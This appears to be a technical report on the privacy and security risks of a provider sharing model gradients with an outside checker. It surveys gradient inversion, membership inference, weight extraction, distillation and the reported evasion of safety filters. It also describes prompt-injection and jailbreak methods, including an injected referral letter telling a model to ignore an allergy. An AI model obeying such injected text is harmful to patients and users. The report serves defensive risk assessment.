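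For example, suppose that each representation has three numbers and the query has two tokens, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). In any mixture of the two, the third number is the sum of the first two. A token represented by (1, 1, 0) fails the test, so it wasn't in the query. With 500 tokens and 4,096 numbers per representation, the mixtures fill only 500 of the 4,096 dimensions, and a wrong token has practically no chance of passing. Because computers round numbers, the attacker has to accept near misses, and measures

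$$D(z) = \lVert z - Pz \rVert$$

where $z$ is a token's representation and $Pz$ is the closest mixture to it. A token counts as present if $D(z)$ is below a small threshold.

The attacker then uses the second layer to find the order of the tokens. The layer's input at each position depends only on the token there and the earlier ones, because these models process text from left to right. The attacker fixes the first token, tries each recovered token as the second, keeps the one that passes the same test in the second layer, and repeats this for the next position. A 16-token query from a vocabulary of 32,000 could be any of about $10^{72}$ texts. The first stage needs at most 512,000 tests to narrow this down, and the second needs a few hundred more. The attacker only has to run the model's first block.

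On GPT-2, Llama 2 and BERT, DAGER recovered texts almost perfectly from gradients that covered up to 128 texts at once. Larger models are not safer, because their longer representations let the attack handle more tokens before it fails. It fails when the query has as many tokens as a representation has numbers, because the mixtures then fill the whole space and every token passes the attack's test. With 4,096 numbers, that happens at roughly 3,000 English words. A question about one drug would be shorter than that, though a patient's complete file might be longer.

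### Results from 2024 to 2026

In work first presented at a conference in 2024, Feng, Chegne and colleagues tested whether inversion still works under realistic language-model training conditions. Training often uses dropout, which randomly switches off neurons and so disturbs the gradient. Some developers also freeze the embedding layer, which holds the token representations, so it produces no gradient. The researchers' attack, GRAB, estimates the dropout pattern together with the text.

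Most of this research, including the work on GRAB, measures success with ROUGE scores. ROUGE-1 measures how many single words or tokens the recovered text shares with the original, ROUGE-2 does the same for neighbouring pairs, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence that appears in the same order in both. A perfect score is 100. On BERT-base, with sentences typically five to nine words long, GRAB scored 88 for single words and 64 for pairs, compared with 76 and 36 for LAMP. GRAB doesn't need the sentences' lengths or labels, but it does need the model's weights and architecture.

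Two studies from 2026 tested larger models. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) targeted gradients that mix many long texts. Its attack assembles plausible candidate sentences, computes each candidate's gradient, and looks for the small set whose gradients add up to the observed one. Kalikman and colleagues designed TIGER to withstand noise and rounding. TIGER gradually adjusts a representation until its activations in the first 15 layers are as close as possible to the mixtures that the gradient reveals. It then picks the nearest token, instead of giving each token a pass or a fail. It repeats this process from 500 random starting points.

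The table gives ROUGE-1 scores for the first three rows and ROUGE-L scores for the two rows on film reviews.

| Attack | Model | Length of each text | Score with fewer texts per gradient | Score with more texts per gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAB | BERT-base (110 million parameters) | 5–9 words | 88 (1 text) | 55 (32 texts) |
| DAGER | Gemma-3-4B | 16 tokens | 94 (1 text) | 86 (8 texts) |
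| TIGER | Gemma-3-4B | 16 tokens | 99 (1 text) | 92 (8 texts) |
| DAGER | GPT-J-6B | film reviews, up to 512 tokens | 58 (4 texts) | 32 (16 texts) |
| SOMP | GPT-J-6B | film reviews, up to 512 tokens | 89 (4 texts) | 76 (16 texts) |

Combining texts in one gradient makes recovery harder, but length alone matters much less. Li and Li found that DAGER remained highly effective on single film reviews. On GPT-2, DAGER took about a minute per review on a consumer graphics card. SOMP worked in five languages, though less well in French and Italian. It still recovered meaningful text when a gradient covered 128 reviews.

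DAGER also failed when Kalikman and colleagues stored the gradients in 16-bit bfloat16. Its score fell to zero, while TIGER's fell only from 99 to 94.5. The researchers kept DAGER's first-layer threshold at the original value of 0.00001, and a looser one might have preserved some accuracy. Because TIGER still scored so high, a provider that sends 16-bit gradients can't rely on rounding to hide the query.

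TIGER needs the number of texts and the length of each, and Kalikman and colleagues tested it on passages of at most 256 tokens. The attacker can't recover text from left to right on EmbeddingGemma-300M, because that model is an encoder, which reads a text in both directions at once. TIGER's token score on that model was 91 for a 16-token text but only 65 for a 256-token one. Its ROUGE-L score for the longer text was 27, so most of the tokens it found were in the wrong order.

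### When the gradient comes from a query

In all these experiments the private text was training data, but the same methods would recover a doctor's question from its gradient. That matters only if the recipient doesn't already have the question.

In most respects, the doctor's question is an easier target than the texts in these studies. The gradient covers one query, so the attacker doesn't have to separate it from others, and models don't use dropout when they answer questions. The probe texts in Grad Detect would not hide the question either, because the gradient depends on every token before the probe, even though the loss covers only a word such as "Sure". DAGER recovers text from the gradient of a similarly limited loss, computed on a single yes-or-no label for the whole text.

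Grad Detect might be slower to attack because it uses the MLP down-projections, whose inputs already combine information from several tokens, whereas DAGER and SOMP begin with the first attention layer. But the identity behind these attacks holds for any plain matrix multiplication. An attacker could still test a text one token at a time by running each possible beginning through the first layer and comparing the result with the gradient, though none of these studies tried this.

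Most of these attacks require the model's weights, which the hospital's checker lacks unless the model is public or someone recovers enough of the weights from the gradients. If the weights leak later, or the provider publishes an old model, anyone who has kept gradients from that model can then run these attacks on them.

One kind of leak doesn't require the model's weights. The embedding layer has one row for each token in the vocabulary. If a token isn't in the query, its row doesn't affect the loss, so the gradient for that row is zero. Feng and colleagues describe earlier work that used the non-zero rows to list the tokens in a training batch. For the doctor's question, the list would include the drug, the dose and the pieces of the patient's surname, but not their order. To read it, someone with the gradient would need only the vocabulary, which some providers publish.

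Using the same matrix for input and output, as some models do, would not prevent this. If the loss covers a single token, the output layer adds a multiple of the last hidden state to every row of the matrix's gradient, so the rows that aren't multiples of it belong to the query's tokens. A provider that releases parameter gradients should therefore leave out those for the embedding layer. This wouldn't affect a detector like Grad Detect, which doesn't use them.

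A checker that also submits its own test questions could learn more. If two queries share only one token, the mixtures in their first-layer gradients overlap only along that token's representation. From enough known questions, the checker could build a dictionary of representations and look for them in the gradients of questions it can't see. This follows from DAGER's theorem for models that add no position information before the first layer, but none of these experiments tested it.

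Activations carry a similar risk. The attack in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also needs the weights, but it requires no knowledge of the text beyond what can be inferred from the size of the data.

### Defences and what they cost

Aggregation helps protect private text in federated learning because the server sees only the sum of many parties' gradients. A checker can't judge one answer from a sum over many. Even if an average were enough, SOMP's results show that averaging over a few dozen queries would not reliably hide their text.

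Another defence is to add noise to the gradient. When Kalikman and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every entry, TIGER still scored 71 at recovering a single 16-token text, while DAGER scored zero with only a hundredth as much noise. Noise hardly affected how well a model trained on such gradients answered questions until the standard deviation exceeded 0.01. A defender could therefore add up to ten times as much noise as the researchers tested the attacks with, with little effect on training.

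In the GRAB study, noise reduced the model's usefulness much more. Feng and colleagues measured usefulness with a correlation coefficient that is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing. The highest noise level they used lowered it from 0.77 to 0.25. The standard measure of a privacy guarantee is $\varepsilon$, which Miranda, Ruzzetti and colleagues (2024) explain in *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models*. Apart from a small chance of failure, including one person's record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^\varepsilon$. At the highest noise level in the GRAB study, $\varepsilon$ was still about 2.4 million, far too large for a meaningful guarantee. Such noise may hinder a particular attack, but it doesn't ensure protection against a better one.

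These drawbacks apply to training, but a checker doesn't train the model. If the checker only needs the gradient's component in a fixed reference direction, noise does less damage than its total size suggests. Independent noise of size $\sigma$ in every entry changes that component by only about $\sigma$, whether the gradient has a thousand entries or a billion. A detector of wrong answers might therefore tolerate noise that makes inversion difficult, but none of these studies tested one.

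Pruning, which sets most of the gradient's entries to zero, has worked badly as a defense. With 99% of the entries removed, one version of GRAB still scored 67, and the model's correlation coefficient fell to 0.45. LAMP recovered almost nothing once 95% were removed, so an early test against LAMP alone would have made pruning look safe.

Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation*, changed the text instead of the gradient. Their defence, GHOST, replaces each token with one that has a different meaning but a similar representation, chosen to keep the model's activations close to those for the original text. A sentence about a compromise that ended months of stalled negotiations became "Becauseromising bizarre concluded THREE kilometers had discouraged tensions." An attacker who inverts the gradient perfectly recovers only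 the replacement text.

Feng, Ma and colleagues ran DAGER on GPT-2 and three Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, one sentence at a time. DAGER scored between 87 and 100 without a defence, and between 2 and 8 with GHOST. They report that GHOST also remained effective against attackers who knew exactly how it worked and had already recovered the altered text.

Pruning left DAGER's scores almost unchanged in the same experiments. This is hard to explain, because DAGER's test fails even when the gradients are rounded to 16 bits, so zeroing entries at random should disrupt it too. The pruning may not have affected the matrices that DAGER reads, so the comparison with GHOST may be less informative than it looks.

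Feng, Ma and colleagues say GHOST reduces accuracy only slightly, but their figures show large drops for some models. The table compares models trained on original text with models trained on altered text.

| Task | Accuracy with original text | Accuracy with GHOST | Loss, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative film review (9 models) | 89–94% | 69–92% | 2–25 |
| Mood of a tweet, three classes (9 models) | 73–79% | 58–63% | 12–19 |
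| Topic of a question, ten classes (9 models) | 64–68% | 45–64% | 4–20 |

For models that write text, GHOST raised perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns the test text a lower probability. On business emails, perplexity rose from 3.4 to 5.6 for Llama-2-7B and from 6.5 to 11.0 for Llama-3-8B. The worst result was 58.7, for Llama-2-13B on news articles.

GHOST would probably not help the hospital, because the checker needs to know whether the model is likely to get the doctor's actual question wrong, and a gradient for the altered question describes how the model handles nonsense text. Feng, Ma and colleagues also designed GHOST on the principle that altered text can change the gradient a great deal while barely changing the loss. In their test on a BERT model, the average difference was 0.47 in the loss and 40 in the gradient. Such a large change in the gradient helps defend against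 inversion, but it would also remove much of the signal the checker needs.

### Whether gradients help to identify training data

Gradients might also help with membership inference, which tests whether a given text was in the training data. *ImpMIA* (2025), a study of image models, explains that training repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the training examples, which pushes the gradients of those examples towards zero. An unusually small gradient is a sign that the example was in the training data.

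A low loss is a sign of the same thing, and it is closely linked to the size of the gradient. The output layer's gradient, $(p - y)h^\top$, depends on $p - y$, the gap between the model's probabilities and the correct answer. With only two possible tokens, if the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69 and the length of $p - y$ is 0.71. At a probability of 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11 and the length to 0.14. An attacker who already knows the loss therefore learns little from the length of $p - y$, so any advantage must come from other features of the gradient.

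Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, argue that there is no such advantage. They show that, under certain assumptions about how training arrives at the weights, the best possible attack depends only on the loss. In a simple version of the argument, training picks weights at random, and the probability of picking particular weights falls exponentially with their total loss on the training data. Including one more record then changes the odds of ending up with weights $\theta$ by

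$$\frac{P(\theta \mid \text{record included})}{P(\theta \mid \text{record excluded})} = C\, e^{-\ell(\theta)/T}$$

where $\ell(\theta)$ is the loss on that record, $T$ measures how random the training is, and $C$ is the same for all weights. The weights enter the right-hand side only through the loss. Once the attacker knows the loss, no gradient or other detail of the model can improve the estimate.

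In *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) reply that this result doesn't hold for stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step training method that developers use. They prove that the best attack on a model trained this way requires its parameters. The attack they derive uses the Hessian, which records how every entry of the gradient changes when each weight changes. For 7 billion weights, it would have about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries. Attackers can avoid writing it all out, but they need to run computations on the model. A checker that receives a gradient in a file, without the weights, would have only one of the inputs the attack needs.

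The reply hasn't ended the disagreement. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) still describes black-box attacks as nearly as effective as white-box ones, because the best strategy depends mainly on the loss. Suri and colleagues have the better argument in theory, since they address the training method in use. But proving that the weights contain extra information doesn't show that there is much of it, or that an attacker would have the resources to extract it from a frontier model.

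Experiments suggest that the benefit of using a model's internal values depends on the kind of model. According to Ranjan and colleagues, attacks that used internal values consistently beat black-box ones on early image networks, but existing white-box attacks often achieve only modest accuracy. Gradient length is also an unreliable signal. *ImpMIA* describes an attack by Gilad Cohen and Raja Giryes that uses a record's estimated influence on the model's prediction for that same record. The attack did well on image models trained on heavily altered copies of their data, where methods based on gradient length failed.

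Much of the recent work on language models doesn't use gradients. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) uses only the loss for each token. Some of the methods it includes for comparison measure how much the loss changes when the text is lowercased, and others compare the loss with that of a model without the fine-tuning. A checker that receives log-probabilities for every token of a text can calculate these losses. A provider that already shares log-probabilities has therefore accepted much of the risk, and it is unclear how much a gradient would add for a large language model.

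Explanations built from input gradients could leak membership in a similar way. By the chain rule, the input gradient also shrinks towards zero as $p - y$ does, so its size reveals something about the loss. A service could hide the size by scaling its word-importance scores to add up to one, as Wang and colleagues did. The pattern of the scores might still differ between texts the model was trained on and other texts.

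The attacker also needs the gradient of the right text. Someone monitoring the hospital's traffic can test only what doctors happen to type, whereas an auditor can submit any record it already holds. Such tests also have a legitimate use, and Suri and colleagues write that auditors as well as adversaries may benefit from access to parameters. For example, a hospital that suspected a provider of training on its records could ask an auditor to test some of them.

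### Extracting training text word for word

None of these experiments shows that gradients help an attacker extract training text verbatim from a finished model. Extraction is harder than inversion or membership inference because the attacker has neither the text nor a gradient computed from it.

The extraction attacks that Miranda and colleagues describe work through prompts. Sometimes a model repeats a memorised passage without anyone intending it, and sometimes an attacker writes a prompt to draw one out. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that repeated prompting alone can make language models reproduce training samples, and it treats membership inference and extraction as parts of a continuum. An attacker can generate many passages and then use membership inference to pick out those the model probably memorised.

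Gradients could help with that second step by providing another signal for telling real training text from invented text. They would be more useful than the loss only to the extent that they improve membership inference. They would help with the first step only if the attacker could also use them to find better prompts, and that kind of search normally needs a target text, which the attacker doesn't have.

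## Attacks on commercial services and what gradients would add

As far as outsiders know, no major provider of closed models sells raw gradients, so there is no record of anyone using them to attack a commercial service. Past attacks on services that exposed less, such as token probabilities, training losses or only the answers, give a rough idea of how much more attackers could do with gradients.

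### Whether anyone already sells gradients

Security researchers generally assume that customers cannot get gradients. *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (2026), a study of attacks on language models, states that methods requiring gradients cannot be applied to most commercial models. The most likely exception would be fine-tuning, where the provider computes gradients on examples that the customer supplies. *Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) found that Google's fine-tuning interface for its Gemini models returned the loss at every training step, but not gradients or weights.

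A fine-tuning service can still reveal something computed from gradients. In the simplest kind of training, one step on example A moves the weights $\theta$ by $-\eta g_A$, where $g_A$ is the example's gradient and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The loss on another example, B, then changes by

$$\mathcal{L}_B(\theta - \eta g_A) - \mathcal{L}_B(\theta) \approx -\eta\, g_A \cdot g_B$$

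If the learning rate is 0.01 and the loss on B falls by 0.002, the product $g_A \cdot g_B$ is about 0.2. Apart from the gradients' lengths, this is the similarity that Grad Detect measures. The measurement would be rougher on commercial services, which use more complicated training rules and may train only a small adapter. But a provider that offers fine-tuning and shows log-probabilities may already be selling a crude score derived from gradients.

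### Copying a layer from probabilities

In 2024, Carlini and colleagues became the first to extract precise information about the weights of a deployed commercial transformer. With OpenAI's permission, they tried this on five of its models, using two ordinary features of its interface. One returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and the other, logit bias, let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers used both to recover the scores of the whole vocabulary, and from enough of those they calculated the output layer, up to an unknown transformation.

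The queries cost $4 for a small model called ada and $12 for a larger one, babbage. They also revealed the length of each model's hidden state (1,024 and 2,048 numbers), which OpenAI had never published. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers stopped after finding this length, which cost $200 and $800. They estimated that extracting the full output layers would have cost about $2,000 and $8,000.

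An output layer is a small part of a model, with 131 million of the 7 billion weights in the earlier example, or less than 2%. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of an attacker copying this layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to other layers.

OpenAI and Google nevertheless changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. As one defence, the researchers suggested forbidding customers from using logit bias and log-probabilities in the same request, since the attack costs ten times as much without the combination. OpenAI had imposed a similar restriction in 2023, when it stopped giving customers log-probabilities for the text of their own prompts. By the time Labunets and colleagues wrote, OpenAI returned log-probabilities for at most 20 tokens at each position, and some other services returned none.

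These restrictions also affect honest checkers. Without log-probabilities for a prompt, a checker can't measure the model's loss on a text the checker chooses. A detector that needs all the logits has to work with only 20. Plain confidence still works if the provider shows any probabilities.

Gradients would make copying the output layer much faster. For babbage, the calculation from parameter gradients would need about 2,048 prompts and 4,096 gradients, while Carlini and colleagues give a figure of under 40 million queries for their own attack. That attack was already cheap, so the saving in money would hardly matter. More importantly, gradients would also remove the unknown transformation and would work without log-probabilities or logit bias. A provider that released gradients for its output layer would therefore undo the restrictions of 2024. It could withhold that layer's gradients,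 which Grad Detect doesn't use, but the gradients of deeper layers might expose weights that no attack on outputs has reached.

### Copying behaviour from answers

Competitors can also copy a model's abilities without learning any of its weights, by training their own model on its answers, which is called distillation. AI companies routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using distillation to build competing models.

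In September 2026, three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and the FBI) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say the companies extracted billions of tokens through ordinary interfaces, cloud services, shared subscriptions and a grey market of resellers, and also obtained the models' written reasoning, which providers often hide. They call distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

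China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. A ministry spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* adds that writers and artists are suing the American companies over their training data.

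Few people dispute that Chinese companies have trained on American models' answers, and some have published papers about it. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 documents, describes a paper in which university researchers turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. People disagree about how much this helps. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms and data.

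Nathan Lambert, who works on the open Olmo models, examined an earlier set of accusations in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 of these exchanges, which Lambert considers negligible. He estimates that the other two companies collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, which could meaningfully improve a model because the comparable stage of Olmo 3's training used about 20 billion. He still doubts that distillation is crucial to the Chinese companies' success.

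*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, gives a technical reason for the same view. Another model's answers mostly give a new model a starting point. The large gains come later, from reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts at problems after a program checks the results. DeepSeek trained a version of its R1 model without that starting point, though less efficiently.

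Lambert and Zyphra both train on text from other companies' models, so they have an interest in playing down the issue, and American companies and agencies have an interest in playing it up. But the sceptics explain where in training the answers help, while the agencies infer their importance from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Some details in the agencies' advisory are also doubtful. The agencies say DeepSeek collected data for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but they list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources, and those models came out in August and September 2025. They also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert considers it unlikely that this data affected K3 because of when the two models came out.

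Distillation needs only the original model's outputs. Parameter gradients would add less than one might expect, because they describe how to change the original model's weights. A copy with a different architecture has no corresponding weights, and it computes its own gradients as it trains.

Gradients could help in a more limited way, by revealing probabilities. As Lambert explains, distillation originally meant training a model to match another's full probability distribution, which commercial interfaces don't provide. The output layer's gradient for a single token contains that distribution. When Milli and colleagues trained copies of deep image classifiers, matching gradients cut the number of queries about tenfold. A similar saving for language models might reduce 16 million exchanges to 1.6 million, but nobody has shown one. If the sceptics are right that reinforcement learning matters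 more, even that saving would not help a competitor much.

The agencies advise providers to monitor for unusual volumes of use and to subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers. This could cause trouble for reliability checkers, because a checker that sends thousands of systematic questions from one account looks much like a distiller. If the provider's filter misclassifies the checker, it will be testing a deliberately worsened model, possibly without either party realising. Any agreement with a checker should exempt its accounts from this treatment.

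### Attacking Gemini with training losses

The fine-tuning case concerned prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document that a model will read. In the hospital, for example, a referral letter could contain text telling the model to ignore a patient's allergy. Labunets and colleagues tested whether the losses reported by Google's fine-tuning interface would help an attacker write such text. Customers could choose training settings that barely changed the model, so the reported loss described the original model.

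The researchers took 40 hidden instructions from a public test set and tried to make them more effective by adding text around them. As a control, they ran the same attack with random numbers in place of the losses. The table shows how often the models followed the instructions.

| Model | Original instruction | Random numbers instead of losses | Real losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.5% | 43.8% | 65.3% |
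| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 61.3% | 82.0% |

The losses added about 21 percentage points on each model, a little over half the total improvement. The rest came from trying many variants and keeping the best. The researchers also reported each instruction's highest success rate over all rounds of the attack, which favours lucky results and inflates the gain over the original instructions. The control experiment used the same scoring, so the 21-point figure is more reliable.

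The same texts succeeded 87 to 89% of the time on the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash, but texts from the control experiment succeeded 83 to 86% of the time, so the losses had added little there. Attacks that tried to send users to a fake password page mostly failed on the two original models.

The researchers told Google about the problem in November 2024. In early April 2025, Google set a minimum learning rate and required batches of at least four examples, so that attackers "can no longer correlate the reported loss values to the individual inputs". Labunets and colleagues doubt that such restrictions can solve the problem in general, because honest developers also need fine control over training. OpenAI had tightened its own limit on the learning rate around January 2025, before the researchers reported anything to it.

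Google's solution depends partly on mixing several inputs together, which wouldn't work here because the checker needs each gradient to come from a single query. If a provider also released the loss, perhaps so the checker could verify the gradient, it would reveal the number that Google decided to hide.

Input gradients would probably have made the attack faster, but not necessarily much more successful. It took about 15 hours per instruction on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours on 1.5 Flash, mostly spent waiting for training jobs. Gradients would also have given information about the whole vocabulary at once, but attackers may not need that much to find text that works. When the researchers simulated the attack on an open model, Gemma-2-9B, testing more than 1,000 candidates per round brought no significant benefit.

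### Searches with and without gradients

The broadest recent study of such attacks, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), found that gradients were not the best tool. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks (attempts by users to make a model break its rules). Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but most failed more than 90% of the time against attacks designed specifically for them.

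The researchers had four kinds of attack available: gradients, reinforcement learning, human attackers, and a search that repeatedly modifies text. They call gradient attacks on language models "still unreliable" and generally recommend the other three. Even with gradients, a well-known attack method needs about 256,000 queries to find 20 tokens of adversarial text. In the clearest direct comparison, against a defence called RPO, the gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time and reinforcement learning 98%.

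People did best, with participants in an online competition collectively succeeding in all of a selected set of cases, compared with 69% for the automated search. The competition had more than 500 participants, though, so this compares a crowd with one program. For each of the 12 defences, the researchers also chose the attack they thought most likely to work instead of running all four. Their results show that attackers can do very well without gradients, but not how often attacks using gradients would have done better.

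Several of the successful attacks did use numerical feedback. Four of the defences were filters that try to recognise malicious text, and the automated search received each filter's confidence score after every attempt. The search beat three of the filters, including Google's commercial Model Armor, more than 90% of the time, and the fourth 71% of the time. Releasing only a gradient-derived score could create a similar risk. If attackers could see the hospital checker's score, they might write a referral letter that produces a wrong answer and also gets past the checker. The provider should give the score to the checker, not to everyone who can send the model text.

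Newer attacks have also worked without the target's gradients. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained one language model to write prompt injections against GPT-5.6-Terra. The trained attacker also succeeded against six models it had not been trained against, including GPT-6-Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The training changes the attacking model's weights, so it needs gradients from that model but only responses from the target.

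### Open models as a substitute

Anyone can compute gradients for a model with public weights. If attacks built on open models worked equally well on closed ones, releasing a closed model's gradients would give attackers almost nothing new. Each attack in the table used gradients from an open model, and the results vary widely.

| Gradients from | Attack tested on | Type of attack | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
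| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B itself | Prompt injection | 61% |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | Prompt injection | 25% |
| Qwen3-4B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Prompt injection | 2% |
| Vicuna-7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Jailbreak | 82% |
| Open models | GPT-4.1 | Jailbreak | 31% |
| Open models | GPT-5 | Jailbreak | 0% |

The first three rows come from *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), which concludes that such attacks mostly work only within a family of models. A version designed to work on many tasks at once did somewhat better on Gemini, but reached only 7.7%. The fourth row comes from *TAO-Attack* (2026), whose success rates were much lower on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models than on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

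The last two rows are from *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026). On GPT-4.1, two methods that used no gradients had success rates of 41% and 43%, though several others did worse than the gradient attack. On GPT-5, every older method failed completely, and the paper's own method reached 19% at best. In many cases, GPT-5 began to write the forbidden answer before a separate filter stopped it. The model's gradients alone would not have helped the attacker get past that filter.

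Shared training data may explain part of the variation. *ThinkTrap* (2025), a study of prompts that make a model produce extremely long answers, found that the prompts transferred well between models fine-tuned on the same data, but much less well to unrelated models or even to others in the same family. Vicuna was trained on conversations that people had with ChatGPT, which may be why attacks built on it worked so well against GPT-3.5 Turbo. If so, distillation could make closed models easier to attack, because an open model trained on Claude's answers might be a better substitute for Claude when developing attacks than other open models. None of these studies tested that.

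Subtler forms of manipulation also lose some of their effect on a commercial model. *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025) used text optimised on Llama-3.1-8B to push items towards the top of a list ranked by a language model. The items reached an average position of 3.4 on that model and similar positions on three other open models, but only 5.8 on GPT-5.1.

Other research is more favourable to the attacker. In *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025), prompts found on open models worked on all five closed models tested, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Prompts that had beaten the more resistant open models transferred best. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) also recommends larger open models as practice targets, because attacks found on weaker models often failed on the largest one.

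*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) gives a more basic reason to doubt that open models can replace the target. It compared 11 models and found that two models can give similar answers while responding very differently to changes in the input. Prompts optimised for one model lowered the accuracy of others by 1.4% on average. A gradient measures this response to small changes, so an open model's gradients may be a poor guide to a closed model that gives the same answers. That makes the closed model's own gradients more valuable both to an attacker and to the hospital's checker, who can't simply run the doctor's question through an open model and use its gradient instead.

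### When the target's own gradients would matter

The extra risk is smallest when the provider built its product on an open model, because attackers can already compute very similar gradients. It is larger for a closed frontier model that resembles no open one. In the Qwen results, which give a rough idea of the difference, attacks succeeded 61% of the time with the target's own gradients, 25% with those of a smaller relative, and 2% with those of an unrelated model. However, Qwen3-4B is a small model, and its larger relatives may be harder to attack even with their own gradients. An attacker with only an unrelated model's gradients could also switch to a method that searches with text alone, as Nasr and colleagues recommend. The added risk therefore depends on how much the target's gradients improve on the best such method, and none of these studies measured that improvement on a frontier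 model.

The risk also depends on whether the attacker can request new gradients, because an adversarial search needs a new gradient after every change to the text. Someone who stole a year of stored gradients for doctors' questions could not run such a search, though the theft would still endanger the patients' privacy and perhaps the model's weights. The thief would want the checker's login to build adversarial inputs, so a provider that gives a checker live access should limit how many nearly identical queries the checker can send.

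These searches use input gradients, which a detector like Grad Detect doesn't need, but a provider can release them by accident through parameter gradients. In the embedding layer, the parameter gradient for a token's row is the sum of the input gradients at every place where that token occurs (plus a term from the output layer if the two layers share a matrix). If a token occurs only once, its row therefore contains its input gradient. This is a second reason to leave out the embedding layer's gradients, which also reveal the words of the query.

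The choice of target text also matters. Jailbreak attackers usually try to make the model begin its answer by agreeing, and "Sure" is one of the probe texts in Grad Detect. An input gradient computed for that probe would show an attacker how to make agreement more likely. Parameter gradients from the middle layers would not show this directly, at least to someone without the weights.

### What the record of incidents leaves out

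No major provider is known to have offered gradients to ordinary customers, so the lack of incidents involving gradients is not evidence that offering them would be safe. The published attacks are also a selective sample. Carlini and colleagues attacked only the five production models for which they could get advance permission. A provider that refuses such tests will have fewer published weaknesses than one that allows them, regardless of how secure it is.

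Some attacks leave little trace. Labunets and colleagues write that their training jobs looked the same to Google as those of ordinary developers. The interface stayed open for more than four months after they reported the problem, and nobody outside Google can know whether others exploited it then or earlier. Another research group discovered the weakness behind the output-layer attack at about the same time as Carlini and colleagues, so someone who didn't intend to publish could have found it too. The agencies say that even the distillation campaigns, which involved millions of exchanges, had been running since at least late 2024, almost two years before the agencies issued their advisory. A few thousand gradient requests from a checker's account would be much harder to notice than those campaigns.

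## Pilots of secure enclaves for outside evaluation

A checker can use a gradient without receiving a copy of it. The hospital's checker could send its detector to the provider, run it next to the model's weights, and get back one score per question. The provider would then worry that the detector might copy the weights, and the checker would worry that the provider might read its labelled test questions or change the code. A secure enclave could settle both worries. Several groups have run model evaluations inside enclaves since 2024, and one has designed an interface that includes gradients, but none has reported computing a gradient in an enclave for an outside evaluator.

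### How an enclave protects both sides

Chip makers designed enclaves to protect a cloud customer from the company that owns the machine. That company could look at the customer's data, or it could run a different program from the one the customer asked for and send back false results. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), a report by staff of Google and several evaluation bodies, distinguishes these two dangers and explains how to extend the protection to two customers who don't trust each other.

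Memory encryption protects against spying. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, the processor encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it. The chip creates a new key each time the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops, so someone who copies the memory gets only scrambled data.

Measurement and attestation deal with false programs. While the machine starts up, each layer of software computes a hash of the next layer before handing over control. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. Together the hashes form the measurement, which covers everything from the firmware to the detector. The chip then signs a report:

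$$\text{report} = \big(m,\ k,\ n,\ \text{Sign}_s(m, k, n)\big)$$

Here $m$ is the measurement, $k$ is a public key that the enclave has just created, and $n$ is a random number chosen by whoever requests the report, so that the machine's owner can't reuse an old report. $\text{Sign}_s$ is a signature that only the chip's secret key $s$ can produce. The manufacturer builds $s$ into the chip and publishes a certificate for it, so anyone can check that the signature came from a genuine chip.

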